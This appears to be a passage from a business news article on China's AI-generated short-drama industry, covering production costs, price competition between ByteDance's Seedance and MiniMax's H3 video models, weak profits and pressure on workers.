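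Budgets explain much of the difference. An ordinary AI short drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $12,000) to make, compared with 400,000 to 500,000 yuan for one with live actors, according to TMTPost's September report *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* ("AI short-drama market peaks, Seedance starts cutting prices"). One studio founder told TMTPost that he never let computing exceed a third of the total cost, because otherwise the work wasn't worth doing.

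That rule leaves very little room for mistakes at the bottom of the industry. A small subcontractor in Zhengzhou was getting about 500 yuan per finished minute in August, while its clients expected the quality that 1,000 yuan used to buy. A third of that 500 yuan, about 167, would buy about six attempts at every shot with Seedance 2.0 at the retail prices a reseller quoted in September, but only two with Seedance 2.5 at 720p. Working as wastefully as the *Hell Grind* team would cost more than 4,000 yuan a minute even with Seedance 2.0. The subcontractor therefore saved Seedance 2.5 for the shots that impress clients, such as a character's first close-up, and made the rest with cheaper models.

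Competition has made Seedance cheaper. In the first half of the year even large customers struggled to get a discount, but by September resellers were offering Seedance 2.0 for as little as 55 percent of the list price and the newer version for 88 percent. One reseller blamed H3, a model that MiniMax released on the same day as Seedance 2.5 and then made free to download. A person close to ByteDance estimated that Seedance had lost about 20 percent of its customers to H3 and said that its revenue had recently begun to fall. These estimates are anonymous, but the discounts are consistent with them. Directors still preferred Seedance for realistic people and complicated movement.

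Cheaper production has not made the dramas more profitable, because every company can now make more of them while viewers have no more time to watch. Only about 2 percent of short dramas in China become hits. Foreign markets looked promising in the spring, but by July so many Chinese teams had entered them that some dramas earned a dollar or less per 10,000 views. One producer's team made five dramas for overseas audiences. Several drew 20 to 30 million views within two weeks, and another passed 40 million, but together they earned less than 200,000 yuan. If they cost as much to make as ordinary domestic dramas, the team spent at least 250,000 yuan on them.

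The hits owe less to the newest model than ByteDance's advertising implies. *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, an AI drama with realistic characters, passed 300 million views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its director had years of experience writing stories for online video, and her team made the first season with a fairly basic tool. They switched to Seedance 2.5 for the second season, and viewers complained that the plot was sillier and the characters looked more artificial. The team was also working faster to keep up with demand, so the new model may not have been the cause.

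Workers have borne much of the pressure. The Zhengzhou subcontractor dismissed nearly ten people in one week while still hiring replacements. Earlier in the year, people who made AI dramas could get a raise by changing companies. By September, some were taking pay cuts to move, and others couldn't find another job.
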